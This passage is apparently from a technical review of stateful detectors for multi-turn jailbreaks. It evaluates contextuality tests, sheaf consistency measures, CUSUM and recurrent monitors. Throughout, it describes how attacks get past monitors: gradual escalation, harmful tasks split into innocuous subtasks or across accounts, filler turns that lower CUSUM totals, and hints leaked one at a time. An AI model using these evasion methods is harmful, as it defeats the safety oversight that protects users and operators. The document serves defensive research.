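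Well-controlled experiments can stay within such limits. *ConteXtuAlity* includes data from an experiment with four contexts in which S is about 2.53 and no question's answer rate shifts by more than 0.6 points. The 59-point shift in the jailbreak experiment is nearly five times the limit for four contexts.

The criterion is deliberately cautious, so data that fail it may still be contextual. If data meet it, any explanation based on answers fixed in advance needs more signalling than the data show.

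### Contextuality-by-Default

Contextuality-by-Default (CbD) corrects for signalling differently. It treats the same question in two contexts as two separate variables and calculates the highest rate at which their answers could match, given how often each is "yes". For the 60% and 40% rates above, that maximum is 80%. The data are contextual if no joint distribution both reproduces all the tables and gives every question its maximum match rate.

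For a loop of n yes-or-no questions, each asked in two contexts, this reduces to a simple test:

S − Δ > n − 2

S is now the largest total we can get by adding or subtracting the n correlations, using an odd number of minus signs. Δ measures signalling, known in CbD as direct influence. To compute it, we score "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, then add up how much each question's average changes between its two contexts. A 10-percentage-point shift in the share of "yes" answers adds 0.2 to Δ.

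Cervantes (2021), in *A note on the relation between the Contextual Fraction and CNT2*, illustrates the method with an experiment on people. Participants chose a character and a characteristic to fit the story of "The Snow Queen". The options varied:

| Character options | Characteristic options | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gerda or the troll | beautiful or unattractive | 0.900 |
| The Snow Queen or the old Finn woman | beautiful or unattractive | 0.838 |
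| The Snow Queen or the old Finn woman | kind or evil | −0.712 |
| Gerda or the troll | kind or evil | 0.894 |

A positive correlation means that people tended to pair the first character with the first characteristic, or the second with the second. Most participants described Gerda as beautiful and kind, but the Snow Queen as beautiful and evil. S is 3.344.

The choice of "kind" also shifted from 81.5% with Gerda and the troll to 45.5% with the other two characters. Together with smaller shifts in the other questions, this makes Δ equal to 1.068. Subtracting Δ from 3.344 gives 2.276, which is above 2, so CbD classes the data as contextual. Cervantes proves that, for loops like this one, an extension of the contextual fraction to data with signalling equals twice a standard CbD measure. The extended fraction is about 0.14 here.

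The corrected criterion of Vallée and colleagues can't confirm this, because the 36-point shift for "kind" is far above its limit. The two methods give different results for the same data. The positive CbD result also doesn't reveal a contradiction in the story, because "kind" describes Gerda in one context and the Snow Queen in another, and two characters can share one trait without sharing the other.

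CbD also has a version for two questions asked in both orders. We take the difference between the correlations in the two orders, then subtract the changes in the two questions' averages. If anything is left, the answers are contextual. Suppose the answers match 90% of the time in one order and 60% in the other. The correlations are 0.8 and 0.2, a difference of 0.6. If the share of "yes" answers changes by 10 points for one question and 15 for the other, we subtract 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which leaves 0.1 as contextuality.

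This version discards the simplest effect of order in a conversation, a change in how often the model outputs "yes". A gradual jailbreak exploits this effect, so the version suits conversations less well than it seems to.

### Large-scale tests with BERT

The largest experiment dates from December 2024. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, used BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words. They built nearly 52 million examples from the Simple English Wikipedia, all with the same template. One example begins with an apple and a strawberry and then gives three descriptions:

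- One of them is red, and the same one is round.
- One of them is round, and the same one is sweet.
- One of them is sweet, and the other one is red.

BERT estimated, separately for each description, whether the first "one" was the apple or the strawberry. Under the corrected criterion, 77,118 examples (0.148%) were contextual, compared with 36,938,948 (71.1%) under CbD. An earlier, smaller data set showed a similar gap, with 3.17% contextual under the corrected criterion and 82.9% under CbD.

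The contradiction in these examples comes from the template. The words "same", "same" and "other" form a Liar cycle whatever BERT predicts, so the ordinary contextual fraction is always 1. BERT's predictions affect only the amount of signalling. An example meets the corrected criterion only if BERT gives the two nouns nearly equal probabilities, between about 42% and 58%, in all three descriptions. This is why contextuality was more common when the two nouns had similar meanings.

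The CbD figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the examples cluster sharply around the threshold. With three contexts, an example counts as contextual if Δ is below 2, and Δ is exactly 2 if BERT picks the same noun with certainty every time. The pair "series" and "sheep", for instance, has a Δ of 1.999. In cases like this, a tiny shift in BERT's confidence can change whether the example counts as contextual.

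### Bell tests on chatbots

A Bell test checks whether S exceeds 2 in a four-context experiment. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2025) reports a Bell test on ChatGPT and Gemini. The models had to choose good examples of the phrase "The Animal Acts". Each context combined one pair of animals (horse or bear, tiger or cat) with one pair of sounds (growling or whinnying, snorting or meowing).

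Each model answered 81 times per context. With a prompt that encouraged imagination, S was 2.25 for ChatGPT and 2.12 for Gemini. With a neutral prompt, it was 3.09 for ChatGPT and 4 for Gemini. An earlier experiment with 81 people gave an S of 2.42. Aerts and colleagues conclude that both human and AI language have a quantum-like structure.

The published tables for ChatGPT show heavy signalling. With the neutral prompt, it chose "snorts" over "meows" every time the animal was a horse or a bear, but only 4% of the time when it was a tiger or a cat. This shift alone adds 1.93 to Δ, while S exceeds 2 by only 1.09, so the result is not contextual by CbD. One row of the table doesn't match the correlation reported for it, but correcting S to fit the row raises the excess only to 1.53. The results for ChatGPT's imaginative prompt and for the human participants aren't contextual by CbD either.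 The simplest explanation is that both ChatGPT and the participants tended to choose the sound that suits the animal.

Sienicki (2026), commenting on the first version of the study, points out that a real Bell test requires the choice of questions to be independent of the hidden state that produces the answers. A chatbot doesn't meet this requirement because its internal state depends on the prompt, which contains the questions. Sienicki also points out that quantum theory limits S to about 2.83, so a value of 4 can't be evidence of stronger quantum entanglement. A safer conclusion is that the answers depend strongly on context.

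For a more convincing test, Sienicki recommends isolated copies of the model in the roles of Alice and Bob, randomly chosen questions, controlled sampling and estimates of uncertainty. But we already know that on ordinary computers S would not exceed 2 in such a test, apart from sampling error. If each copy sees only its own question, the answers can be related only through information the copies shared beforehand, and Bell's theorem then sets that limit.

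Other Bell tests on language models use ambiguous words. *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025) put pairs such as "trunk" and "bow" into one sentence and asked models with different personas to choose a meaning for each. Agostino and colleagues extended this kind of test to models whose sizes span four orders of magnitude. A value of S above 2 in these tests shows that the interpretations depend on the pair of words. The effect counts as contextuality only if it remains after correcting for changes in how often the models choose each meaning.

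### Contextuality in harmless text

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) applied the question-order version of CbD to five models with between 7.6 and 22 billion parameters. The models had to fill in a pronoun in sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash". The researchers sometimes put another sentence first, in which "she" or "he" referred to the technician. That pronoun gives no information about the customer, so it shouldn't affect the answer.

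For most models, the first pronoun predicted the answer better than gender stereotypes about the person's role or any other feature tested. By the CbD test, between 19% and 52% of the 180 sentence pairs were contextual, depending on the model. The share also depended on the order in which the prompt listed "she" and "he". For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs were contextual with one order and 3% with the other.

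The exact percentages may be unreliable. The researchers fixed the first pronoun and measured only the second, so the correlations depend on how often the analysis assumes each first pronoun occurs. The formula printed for the correlation multiplies the two average answers together. With that formula the test could never give a positive result, so the reported figures must come from another calculation. Any value above zero counts as a positive result, so sampling error can change the result for a borderline pair.

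None of the sentences involved manipulation, so if the percentages are roughly right, a detector that treated contextuality as a warning sign would have wrongly flagged between 19% and 52% of the pairs.

### What a live conversation can supply

A conversation happens once, so each question has only one recorded answer in each context. Such a record can never show contextuality, whatever the conversation contains:

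- If every question has the same answer in both its contexts, the answers form a complete list that explains everything. The contextual fraction is 0.
- If some question has different answers, its share of "yes" jumps from 0% to 100%. The signalling fraction is then 1, so the corrected criterion can't be met. CbD also gives a negative result, because fixed answers always have a joint distribution.

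To get statistics, a monitor has to ask a judge model about the same saved transcript many times. Each call must start from a fresh copy, or the earlier answers will influence the later ones. The monitor can't ask the user to repeat the conversation, so it measures the variation in the judge model's answers.

The table estimates how many calls are needed for the example with p = 0.85, where the true contextual fraction is 0.4 and there is no real signalling. Each call returns a pair of answers. The last column gives the chance that random variation alone makes the "yes" rates for a given question differ by 5 points or more, enough to prevent a positive result.

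| Answers per context | Total calls | Standard error of the contextual fraction | Chance of a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 0.21 | 84% |
| 200 | 800 | 0.05 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

A few hundred answers per context are enough to estimate the contextual fraction, but ruling out signalling takes about a thousand. Even with only four questions, checking a 20-turn conversation after every turn would take 80,000 calls. A weaker effect would need more calls, because it leaves less room for accidental signalling.

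Both ways the monitor can question the judge also have a problem. If it gives each question to a separate copy of the judge, S can't exceed 2, so there is no contextuality to find. If it gives both questions to one copy, the answers may depend on which questions are paired for reasons that have nothing to do with the user, as with the coin-flipping program.

### Auditing a judge model offline

These demands matter less when nobody is waiting for a verdict. Before using a judge model, an organization could run it on a fixed set of transcripts, as many times as its resources allow. This would test whether the judge's answer to one question depends on which other questions are asked with it.

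Tuan (2026), in *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing*, carried out a small audit of this kind on four invented business cases. The four questions were whether an action was permitted, whether it was risky, whether someone should escalate it, and whether the evidence was ready. Versions of Qwen and Gemma answered four pairs of these questions 12 times each, for every case and under each of two kinds of instruction, which produced 384 pairs of answers from each model.

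After the CbD correction, the estimated contextuality was zero in every group, even though some answers shifted considerably between contexts. In one insurance case, Gemma had an S of 23/6, or about 3.83, close to the maximum of 4. But the correction, Δ, was 11/6, exactly the amount by which S exceeded 2.

An earlier version of the analysis subtracted only half of Δ, because it measured the shifts in probabilities rather than in averages of outcomes coded as 1 and −1. That mistake gave the same insurance case a score of 11/12, which looks like strong contextuality. Anyone who uses CbD should check this factor of two.

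Twelve answers per context are too few to rule out contextuality, as Tuan acknowledges. The models also rarely varied their answers. Gemma gave the same pair all 12 times in 30 of 32 combinations of case, instruction and context, and Qwen did so in 26. These data are close to the one-answer case, where contextuality can't appear.

The audit's most useful finding was the signalling. If a judge calls a request harmful 80% of the time when asked only about harm, but 50% of the time when also asked whether the user seems polite, its operator should know. The operator can detect this by testing whether the two percentages differ, without a joint distribution.

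### Contextuality as a measure of memory

Contextuality can also indicate how much memory a program needs to reproduce a set of data. *k-Contextuality as a Heuristic for Memory Separations in Learning* (Teo, Tomesh and colleagues, 2025) studies hidden Markov models, programs that read their input one item at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of internal states they are in.

Data are strongly contextual if every complete list of answers includes a combination that never occurs. They are strongly k-contextual if, however we divide the contexts into k groups and choose a list for each group, at least one list includes a combination that never occurs in its group's contexts. Teo and colleagues prove that a hidden Markov model of such data needs at least k + 1 states to avoid ever producing an impossible answer, because the contexts served by one state must all be compatible with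 a single list.

In the four-question example with p = 1, no single list fits. Two lists are enough, one for the first three contexts and another for D and A. The data are therefore strongly 1-contextual but not strongly 2-contextual, and the theorem gives a lower bound of two states, or one bit of memory.

With p = 0.85, the theorem no longer requires any memory, because every combination of answers sometimes occurs and so every list is allowed. The same is true whenever a language model gives each possible answer at least a small probability. In a small sample, rare answers may not appear, which can make the data look strongly contextual when they aren't.

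The number k is also hard to compute. With n contexts, the exact method needs on the order of n! × n³ steps, and n! alone is more than 3.6 million for ten contexts. Teo and colleagues offer faster methods whose estimates were usually right or one too high on small random examples. An estimate that can be too high doesn't prove a program needs that much memory. They tested the methods on random data, quantum measurements and DNA sequences, but not on conversations.

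An example from Teo and colleagues shows that conversations can need memory for a reason other than contextuality. The sentence "That bat is black" needs one Spanish translation after a sentence about a zoo and another after a sentence about baseball, so a translator has to remember the earlier sentence. Here the answer to the same question changes with the context. This is signalling, which the definition of contextuality they use excludes.

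The puzzle-hunt assistant needs five bits of memory even though neither effect is present, because the letters never contradict each other and never change. A designer who used k to decide how much a detector should remember would give it too little memory.

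## Whether manipulation is a kind of inconsistency

The four-step argument for detecting manipulation with sheaves and contextuality uses "global failure" in two senses. The second step is the claim that the whole conversation fails a global check, where failure means doing something forbidden. The third step is the claim that these theories measure the gap between local and global agreement, where failure means that the pieces don't fit together.

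### Whether each turn passes

Some attacks are designed to satisfy the first step, that each turn passes a local check. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) is a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into three to nine subtasks. The split separates what an action does from the details that make it harmful. For example, one subtask might ask for a script that empties a folder, and another might choose the folder. To test whether the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers showed each one to three guard models without the parent task or the neighbouring subtasks.

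Other multi-turn attacks don't satisfy it. *Evaluating and Mitigating Contextual Vulnerabilities in LLMs* tests models on 1,500 generated scenarios based on psychological manipulation. Conversation history raised the failure rate of GPT models' defences by up to 32 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost unaffected. Its remedy, "pretext stripping", is a re-evaluation of the last message without the history. This can only work if the last message looks harmful on its own, in which case that message is enough evidence for a per-turn detector.

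### Four ways for a whole to fail

The second step says that the whole conversation fails, which can mean four things:

- Contradiction: the turns cannot all be true together.
- Drift: the conversation has moved far from its start.
- Accumulation: acceptable parts add up to harm without contradicting one another.
- Breach: the whole does something the policy forbids.

A defender wants to detect policy breaches. People often contradict themselves or change the subject without breaking any rule, so contradiction and drift are at most warning signs of a breach. Accumulation always involves harm, so it is a breach whenever the policy covers that harm.

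*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines the harm a monitor should look for as a harmful intent that either a single message realizes by itself or several messages entail together. This definition does not require the messages to contradict each other.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal example with two capabilities and a forbidden outcome that requires both. An agent with only one capability is safe, but two agents with different capabilities can reach the outcome together. The capabilities don't overlap, so they cannot conflict, and they combine in exactly one way. In sheaf terms, gluing succeeds, and the combined capabilities cause the harm. The third step of the argument therefore fails for accumulation.

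Spera also proves that this cannot happen in a graph where each link means that one capability is enough to reach another. Such a graph cannot represent that two capabilities are both necessary unless a designer adds an artificial node for the combination.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that approving agents one at a time cannot separate safe pairs from harmful ones. Suppose agents A1 and B1 do harm together, as do A2 and B2, but the mixed pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 are safe. We want a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on it. Because the mixed pairs are safe, all four agents must be on the list, but then the list also approves the harmful pair A1 with B1. The same reasoning applies to turns, so it supports giving a detector memory of earlier turns. It doesn't support measuring disagreement, because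 the agents in each harmful pair work together perfectly.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes a similar point about skills, which are bundles of capabilities for agents. Safe skills can form an unsafe combination, although every skill in a safe combination is itself safe. The number of possible arrangements of capabilities grows quickly as skills are combined. A skill with two capabilities allows four arrangements if order matters and nothing repeats, while two such skills together allow 64. Checking the skills separately covers only eight of these.

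A safe conversation can contain a turn that looks unsafe on its own. If a vet describes an animal and then asks about the lethal dose of a drug, the question looks worse without the earlier turn. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), judge models did consistently better on a set of novel prompts when they received information explaining the request, but the extra information made no significant difference on a multilingual set.

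Ordinary work also often combines parts into something new. Spera analysed 900 tool-use trajectories from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that depended on several earlier ones together. A detector therefore can't treat such combinations as suspicious in themselves, and needs a specification of which outcomes are forbidden.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the four meanings to six cases. The last column shows how a consistency measure would do if it compared turns with one another but had no access to the policy.

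| Case | Contradiction | Drift | Accumulation | Breach | Consistency measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, coherent escalation | No | Yes | No | Yes | Misses it, unless it compares turns with the start |
| Harmless change of subject | No | Yes | No | No | Wrongly flags it if it compares turns with the start |
| Harmful task split into useful parts | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Misses it |
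| Claim of authority contradicted later | Yes | Not necessarily | No | If the user lacked the authority | Catches the contradiction |
| Novelist and attacker who type the same words | No | Same for both | Same for both | Perhaps only the attacker's | Gives both the same score |
| Task split over separate accounts | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Misses it, even if the defender links the accounts |

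Distance from the start cannot separate the escalation from the change of subject, because they may differ only in whether they break a rule.

When an attacker splits a task across several requests, a coherent conversation can help the attacker. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) had a weaker model break tasks into requests for a stronger one. On 12 test tasks, the solve rate was 27.8% when the weaker model chose all the requests in advance and 63.9% when it chose them turn by turn. The stronger model solved 44.4% when it received the tasks directly. These figures measure success at the tasks, not evasion of a monitor. But they suggest that requests that fit the conversation best can also be the most useful to an attacker, and a consistency measure would not flag them.

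An attacker can also hide the parts of a harmful task among unrelated requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes attacks in which every second request is harmless and has nothing to do with the task. Ten such turns contain nine switches between subjects. If each switch covers a distance of 1, the energy between neighbouring turns is 9. A harmless conversation that alternates between a spreadsheet and a birthday card for ten turns gets the same score.

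A consistency measure works best on false claims of authority. If a user claims to own a server and later asks how to find out who owns it, a detector that recorded the first claim can catch the conflict, as it could have with the bulk-mail operator in the Cisco Talos logs. However, it can also flag an honest user who corrects a mistake, and it will miss an attacker whose claims stay consistent.

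The novelist and the attacker produce identical transcripts. If they need different verdicts, Heng's aliasing theorem implies that no detector using only the transcript can classify both correctly.

Linking the separate accounts reveals a coherent plan, so there is still no contradiction to measure. Sometimes the defender can't link the accounts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* points out that agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms, so no single monitor can read all their contexts.

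### Adding the policy as a piece

A supporter of the proposal can reply that the cover leaves out the safety policy. A designer could add a node for the policy, fix its value at 0, meaning "no forbidden content", and join it to a hub that holds the whole conversation. The restriction map from the hub would produce a harm score, and any score above 0 would disagree with the policy. Every breach would then count as a gluing failure, whether it came from contradiction, drift or accumulation.

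This is mathematically sound, but the detection now happens in the restriction map. If the map gives a conversation a harm score of h, the energy on the edge is h², so flagging conversations with an energy above 0.25 is the same as flagging those with a harm score above 0.5. The recall, false-positive rate and AUROC are therefore the same as those of the classifier that produced h.

In the password example, the difficulty is recognizing what each reply reveals. Suppose the hub holds five numbers, one per letter, each set to 1 once the assistant has revealed that letter. The restriction map adds them up. The energy is 16 after four letters and 25 after five, so a threshold of 20 separates the two cases. But a program first has to recognize that "it comes between Q and S" reveals the letter R. If it misses that hint, the energy stays at 16 even though the player has the whole password.

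The policy node also needs a definition of harm. Spera's method takes a fixed set of forbidden outcomes and the rules for reaching them, and uses a list of minimal unsafe sets. Each is an unsafe combination of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include one of these sets. Checking a group against a finished list is fast, but deciding whether a combination belongs on the list is coNP-complete, so no known method decides this quickly in every case.

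Such a list works for a password because the forbidden outcome is known. For general misuse, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that nobody can give the monitor the set of harmful intents in advance. A policy node for an open-ended chatbot would therefore need a general harm classifier, which is what the sheaf was supposed to improve on.

In Yokoyama's formal version, which adds a fixed reference to a sheaf, the inconsistencies that the reference can reveal depend on which data it uses. In one example, the nodes form a cycle and each holds two numbers. If the reference uses only the first number, it cannot reveal inconsistencies in the second number around the cycle.

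Yokoyama's theorems also require the reference to read from each node only the information that every restriction map to a neighbouring edge preserves. If an edge compares two turns only on who owns a server, the reference can't read a threat from either turn. A designer can avoid this limit by joining the policy node to the turns with ordinary edges, but then the theorems about the reference no longer apply.

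Adding a component can work well when the rule is simple and a program enforces it. In one of Heng's experiments, a team of agents had to share 20 command runs. The team exceeded the limit in all five tests when the agents couldn't see the running total, and in four of five when they could. When a program kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team never exceeded the limit. Heng also found that conventional tools such as ledgers and version checks matched the general framework wherever they already held the relevant data.

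Sometimes a designer can replace the global rule with local ones. Heng gives the example of dividing a shared budget into fixed quotas, so that each agent only has to check its own spending. In the puzzle hunt, the assistant could refuse to give anyone the fifth letter. A per-turn check would then enforce the rule, however many friends the player recruits. Players would get less help, and one with four letters might still guess the word.

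### What the sheaf can still add

A sheaf with a separate edge for each rule can show which rule a conversation has broken, but if the edge leads from a hub, it doesn't show which turns are responsible. A program can look for them by deleting turns one at a time and keeping each deletion if the remaining turns still break the rule. In the farewell speech, this can leave only the last draft, which a filter on the assistant's replies might have caught by itself. In the password example, it leaves all five hints, so no single turn is responsible.

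Deciding how to correct an inconsistency can be harder than finding it. Heng shows that a program can detect an inconsistency in a network of "same" and "opposite" labels in linear time, but that finding the fewest labels to change to make the network consistent is NP-hard.

A sheaf can also combine different kinds of checks. Suppose a hub estimates whether the user owns a server, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The transcript and a summary of it both give 1, while an official record gives 0. With equal weights, the estimate that minimizes the energy is 2/3. The official record then contributes 4/9 to a total energy of 6/9, so the most reliable source looks like the one at fault. This happens because the summary is counted as separate evidence, even though it only repeats the user's claim.

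If the designer gives the official record ten times the weight, the estimate falls to 1/6. The transcript and the summary then contribute 25/36 each, and the record contributes 10/36. The sheaf shows where the sources conflict, but the designer has to know which one to trust. A regression trained on labelled conversations could learn similar weights from the same three inputs.

### Inconsistency in the model's own commitments

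A gradual escalation may contain no contradiction in the user's messages, but it can make the model behave inconsistently, fulfilling a request after ten turns that it would have refused at the start. This kind of inconsistency is known as signalling in contextuality theory.

The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency is common in successful attacks. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time when the request was made outright and 71% of the time after a gradual approach, so at least 83% of the successful gradual attacks must have involved requests that the model refused when asked outright. For Llama-3, the figure is at least 65%.

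A monitor can check a model's commitments without disturbing the conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model had to select a target and keep to it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate context and asked the model there which target it had chosen. The drift rate is the number of changes divided by the number of turns.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about safety and moral dilemmas before and after ten rounds of debate or persuasion by another model. GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7% of cases after debate and in 72.7% after persuasion based on information. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%.

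Models also changed positions after harmless reading. In a separate experiment, they answered political questions before and after reading long texts by political and historical figures. GPT-5 changed its stated position 13.5% of the time and Grok 4 27.2%. If the changes were independent, a monitor that asked five such questions and flagged any change would flag about 52% of GPT-5's reading sessions and 80% of Grok 4's. The persuasion and reading experiments used different questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a general alarm for changed opinions would flag many harmless users.

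It could also miss changes in a model's behaviour. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its choice of action in 40% of cases and its stated position in 24.9%. In longer tests of persuasion, stated positions shifted early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. An agent's monitor would therefore need to test actions as well as stated positions.

A model that holds a steady position is not necessarily right. *BeliefShift* (2026) tested how well older models tracked users' changing beliefs over several sessions. GPT-4o followed genuine changes accurately but also drifted without evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted drift but missed genuine changes.

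A narrower test would check only whether the model still refuses what it would have refused at the start. The best evidence for this approach comes from training rather than detection. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treated a jailbreak as an inconsistency between a model's responses to a "clean" prompt, which contains only the request, and a "wrapped" prompt, which adds the jailbreak text. They trained models to respond to the wrapped prompt as the models had responded to the clean one.

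On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this training reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. A second method made the model's internal states similar for the two prompts. It caused fewer unnecessary refusals but stopped fewer attacks. The average attack success rate across two test sets was 38.1% with this method, compared with 5.7% with the first.

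Both methods assume that the model handles the clean prompt correctly. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained only on cases where the model refused the clean version and answered the wrapped one. They warn that training without this filter could make a model consistently unsafe. A detector based only on inconsistency would similarly miss any harmful request that the model also fulfils when asked outright.

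Applying this test to a conversation also requires a clean version of the request. Irpan and colleagues had the clean prompts because they added the wrappers themselves, and they call unwrapping arbitrary harmful prompts impractical. In a Crescendo attack, the user's last message may only ask for an article about "that", which is unclear without the earlier turns. In a split task, no message contains the full request. A program would have to infer the user's aim before it could ask a fresh copy of the model about it, and that inference is most of the detection problem.

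A monitor could instead show the model's latest reply to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the copy would have written it. If the main model has already complied, the two disagree exactly when the fresh copy answers no, so the comparison gives the same result as using the fresh copy as an ordinary per-turn filter on replies.

With such a filter, nobody has to list every forbidden outcome, because the model's own training supplies the policy. It could catch the last draft of the farewell speech, but it might also flag the answer about a lethal dose, because it wouldn't have the vet's explanation. It would also let through all five letters of the password if they were given one at a time.

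## Simpler detectors that remember the conversation

A stateful detector's memory can be anything from the full transcript to a single number. Like a hub, it has to hold whatever the verdict depends on, but it doesn't need restriction maps or joint distributions.

### Rereading the whole conversation

The most direct design gives a classifier the full transcript after every turn. This discards no text, but it takes a lot of computation. A standard transformer compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other, so doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the comparisons.

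*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conversation with 24 messages of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens in total. Reading it once takes about 37.7 million comparisons between tokens in each layer of the network. A monitor that rereads the conversation from the start after every message makes about 321 million per layer. Saving the model's intermediate results between readings avoids most of this repetition.

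Giving a detector more of the conversation doesn't always make its verdicts more accurate. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the F1 scores of four language models with the whole conversation and with only its last five turns.

| Model | Whole conversation | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
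| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.42 | 0.51 |

They think the harmless early turns dilute the signal. Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues give the same explanation for the poor results of longer windows with GradSafe. But half of the attacks in this test had seven turns or fewer, so five turns covered most of a typical attack. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about attacks whose decisive turn came many turns earlier.

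These are also small models, and larger ones can do better. When Hu, Salih and colleagues had Claude models classify a different set of conversations, recall was 59.1% for Sonnet 4, 66.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 78.3% for Opus 4.7. The false-positive rate also rose, from 3.8% to 4.3% and then 5.8%, so part of the gain may come from the newer models flagging conversations more readily.

### Keeping a running total

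The cheapest memory is a single number. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that picks up small but persistent changes. Applied to a conversation, it works as follows:

1. A per-turn classifier gives the new turn a risk score from 0 to 1.
2. The detector adds this score to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance.
3. If the total is below zero, the detector sets it to zero.
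4. If the total reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

As a formula:

new total = max(0, old total + score − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 0.2 and the threshold is 1. An ordinary per-turn filter runs alongside and flags any turn that scores 0.5 or more. Six mildly suspicious turns then give these totals:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
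| Score minus allowance | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Running total | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.15 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at turn 6, while the per-turn filter never does. The filter is still necessary because even a turn with the maximum score of 1 adds only 0.8 to CUSUM's total, which is too little to raise an alarm by itself.

The allowance prevents long conversations from triggering an alarm just because they are long. Without it, a harmless chat that scores 0.1 on every turn would reach the threshold after ten turns. The floor at zero prevents an attacker from using harmless turns to offset later suspicious ones. Without it, 20 harmless turns with a score of 0.1 would bring the total down to −2, and the six suspicious turns would then raise it only to −0.85.

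Attackers can still use harmless turns to lower the total. If an attacker follows each of the six suspicious turns with one that scores 0, the total never exceeds 0.30. A smaller allowance would help, but it would also produce more false alarms. Some honest users would trigger the alarm even with the present settings. If a toxicology student's questions all score 0.4, each adds 0.2 to the total, which reaches the threshold at turn 5.

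CUSUM also makes little use of order. In the table, the total never touches the floor, so the same six scores in any order would end at 1.15. The final total therefore doesn't show the rising pattern that helped attacks on Llama-3 succeed. CUSUM can also only add up suspicious content that the per-turn classifier detects. If each letter of the password scores 0.05, the total stays at zero.

Other detectors accumulate different information. In their paper on SpecGuard, Li and colleagues say that SafeDream accumulates a learned estimate of safety across turns, and that TurnGate finds the earliest turn at which the user gains a complete harmful capability. Cumulative query auditing, an idea from database privacy, tracks what all the answers so far reveal together and checks each new request against that record. The five-bit memory in the puzzle hunt is a small example. It catches the fifth letter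 because it stores which letters the player has instead of how suspicious each request looked.

### A learned memory

A program can also learn what to store. DeepContext uses a recurrent neural network, which updates a fixed-size memory each time a new item arrives. At every turn it goes through three steps:

1. A version of the language model BERT, adapted to safety data, turns the user's message into a vector. It gives the most weight to the words that matter for safety policies.
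2. The recurrent network combines this vector with its memory, which consists of three layers of 2,048 numbers.
3. A classifier uses both the updated memory and the vector for the current message to estimate the probability of an attack.

The third step includes the current message directly so the detector can catch an openly harmful request even when the memory contains nothing suspicious.

For each number in the memory, the update is:

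new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate value

The network computes both z, a gate between 0 and 1, and the candidate value from the current message and the old memory. Suppose a suspicious turn leaves one number in the memory at 0.8, and ten harmless turns follow, each with a candidate value of 0. If z is 0.1 every time, the number falls to about 0.28. If the network has learned to set z to 0.01 for small talk, the number falls only to about 0.72. The gate may therefore protect DeepContext from the filler turns that defeat CUSUM. If the gate were constant and the candidates didn't depend on the old memory, the update would be a moving average like those in HoloAegis.

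Albrethsen and colleagues trained the network on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. They tested it on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations that were not in the training data. Recall was 0.83, precision was 0.86 and F1 was 0.84. These figures imply that it flagged about 28 of the harmless conversations, or 3.5%. Granite Guardian had a similar false-positive rate, about 3%, but its recall was only 0.57.

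DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds per turn on a T4, an inexpensive graphics processor, and needs 2 gigabytes of memory. Because its memory of the conversation has a fixed size, the computation per turn doesn't grow as the conversation gets longer. Its speed advantage over the alternatives is less certain, since the paper gives Granite Guardian's time as 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another.

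Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the accuracy to memory and call the result a victory of "state over scale". But they also found that DeepContext came first on JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts where memory can't help, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the runner-up. So at least some of its advantage must come from its encoder or training data. Three of the test's sources also supplied training data, though not the same conversations. To isolate the effect of memory, someone would have to train the same network with its memory reset at every turn.

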